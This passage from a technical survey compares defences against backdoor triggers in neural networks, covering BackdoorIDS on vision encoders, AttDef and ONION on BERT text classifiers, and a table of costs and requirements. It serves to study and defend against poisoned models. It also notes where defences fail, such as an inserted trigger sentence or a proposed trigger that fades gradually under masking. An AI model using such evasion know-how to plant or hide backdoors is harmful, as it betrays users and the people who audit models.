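where $s$ is 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of enough others. Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.004 apart on average. With $s=5$ the radius is 0.02, and a slow drift stays in one group. For a triggered image, the distance might be 0.0002 and the radius 0.001, so a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. BackdoorIDS flags any image whose embeddings do not form a single group. (All figures in this example except $s$ are invented.)

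| Backdoored encoder and trigger | Triggered images detected | Clean images flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, white square | 95.8% | 17.4% | 0.03 s |
| ResNet-34, white square | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.03 s |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, computed patch | 93.1% | 28.4% | 0.22 s |
| CLIP with a vision transformer, computed patch | 95.8% | 25.8% | 0.20 s |
| LLaVA-1.5's encoder, computed pattern over the whole image | 97.0% | 23.8% | 3.23 s |

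Flagging a quarter of all clean images is too much for most uses. Coarser masking, with 8 by 8 patches, cut the false alarm rate on the CLIP transformer from 25.8% to 6.7%, but detection also fell, to 86.4%. A 6.7% false alarm rate is still too high where triggers are rare.

BackdoorIDS detects triggers but doesn't remove them. Huang and colleagues count every flagged clean image as an error, and by that measure accuracy on clean images fell by 13 to 19 points. A defender could instead pass flagged images to a repair step. The masking sequence might provide that step, since the embedding just after the jump should reflect the image's real content, but by then the mask may have covered much of the image.

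The last row of the table roughly indicates how much of a spread-out trigger must be removed to disable it. BackdoorIDS detected 97% of the whole-image triggers with at most three quarters of the image masked, and Huang and colleagues say triggers tend to fail when the mask covers almost half of them. If that is typical, removing a few salient regions would not be enough. This is only rough evidence, though, because nearly a quarter of clean images also produced a split.

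BackdoorIDS relaxes the need for gradients, clean examples and a localized trigger, but it still assumes that the trigger dominates. Huang and colleagues report no attack aimed at the method. An obvious one would be to train a trigger whose effect fades gradually as the mask grows.

### Deleting trigger words from text

Text classifiers can have backdoors that respond to an inserted word or sentence. The text defence closest to the Grad-CAM procedure is AttDef, from *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It computes how much each word contributed to the prediction, masks the highest-scoring words and classifies the text again.

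AttDef measures each word's contribution to the prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of the predicted class back through the network and divides it among the words. It replaces each suspicious word with a placeholder for a missing word. BERT, the classifier in the main tests, learned to handle such placeholders during pretraining, so the defence needs no inpainting model.

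The defender sets the threshold on clean validation texts, much as in Februus and with the same 2% limit. Before masking anything, AttDef runs the text through ELECTRA, a separate language model that detects out-of-place words. If ELECTRA finds none, AttDef passes the text to the classifier unchanged.

A defender who also has the poisoned training data can run the same analysis on it and compile a list of likely trigger words. AttDef then masks these words wherever they appear. The table shows average results over four attacks, three that insert single words and one that inserts the sentence "I watched this 3D movie."

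| Texts | Reduction in attack success | Loss of clean accuracy | True triggers among the listed words | Share of triggers on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 64.6 points | 2.1 points | 19% | 33% |
| OLID, offensive posts | 71.1 points | 1.2 points | 32% | 77% |
| AG News, news topics | 98.4 points | 3.4 points | 9% | 85% |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 85.8 points | 4.8 points | 4% | 65% |

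Overall, attack success fell by 80 points and clean accuracy by 2.9, but only 16% of the listed words were real triggers. For one attack on the film reviews, the list contained none of the trigger words, yet the success rate still fell by 90.7 points. The check on each text may have caught those triggers, or AttDef may have masked so many words that the triggers no longer mattered.

AttDef is much less effective when the defender has only the finished model, which is the usual situation for removal defences. It then lowered attack success by 48 points on average, so about half the attacks still worked. Li and colleagues compare it with ONION, which deletes each word in turn and uses another language model to check whether the text reads more naturally without it. AttDef did about 4 points better on average, but on the offensive posts it lowered attack success by only about 24 points, compared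 with 63.5 for ONION. Against the inserted sentence on SST-2, it lowered attack success only from 100% to about 77%. A sentence can spread its influence over several ordinary words, so no single word has to stand out.

Masking a harmless word can reverse the meaning of a text. In "not a good film", the word "not" probably contributes most to a negative prediction, and without it the phrase reads as praise. The check with ELECTRA limits this damage. On a clean SST-2 model, AttDef lowered accuracy by 7.7 points without the check and by 1.7 with it. However, the check also lowered the average reduction in attack success on that dataset from 56.7 to 50.7 points, so more attacks succeeded.

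AttDef applies the procedure to text without inpainting, but otherwise has almost all the same requirements. The defender needs the model's weights and labelled clean texts, and the trigger must consist of inserted words that dominate the prediction. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* does not meet this last requirement.

### Costs and requirements compared

The figures for harm to clean inputs in this table come from different models and tasks, so they are only rough. A range shows the lowest and highest result across the tests described above.

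| Defence | Access and data needed | Triggers tested | Loss on clean inputs | Run time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Predicted labels | Small patches, pieces, two triggers, sample-specific shapes | 6.1 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on ImageNet-10 | About 7 s reported on ImageNet-10; 5.87 s for one diffusion repair |
| Masked autoencoder | Predicted labels | Small patches, faint corner noise, sample-specific shapes; overlay and warp in a partial version | 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 12.8 on 100 ImageNet classes | Not reported; about 50 restorations |
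| ZIP | Model outputs only | Patches, overlay, warp, steganographic noise | 12 to 17 points on encoders with a classifier | Not reported in these comparisons |
| SampDetox | Model outputs only | Patches, overlay, warp, steganographic noise | 9 to 16 points on encoders with a classifier | Not reported in these comparisons |
| CleanSight | Attention weights, control of the running model, 200 clean examples | Patches, overlay, warp, steganographic noise | Between an 11-point gain and a 13-point loss on image questions | Not reported |
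| BackdoorIDS (detection only) | Encoder outputs | Patches, one whole-image pattern | 13 to 19 points if flagged images count as errors | 0.03 to 3.2 s |
| AttDef | Weights, labelled clean texts; training data for the better results | Inserted words, one inserted sentence | 2.9 points with training data | 3.13 times faster than ONION; no absolute time |
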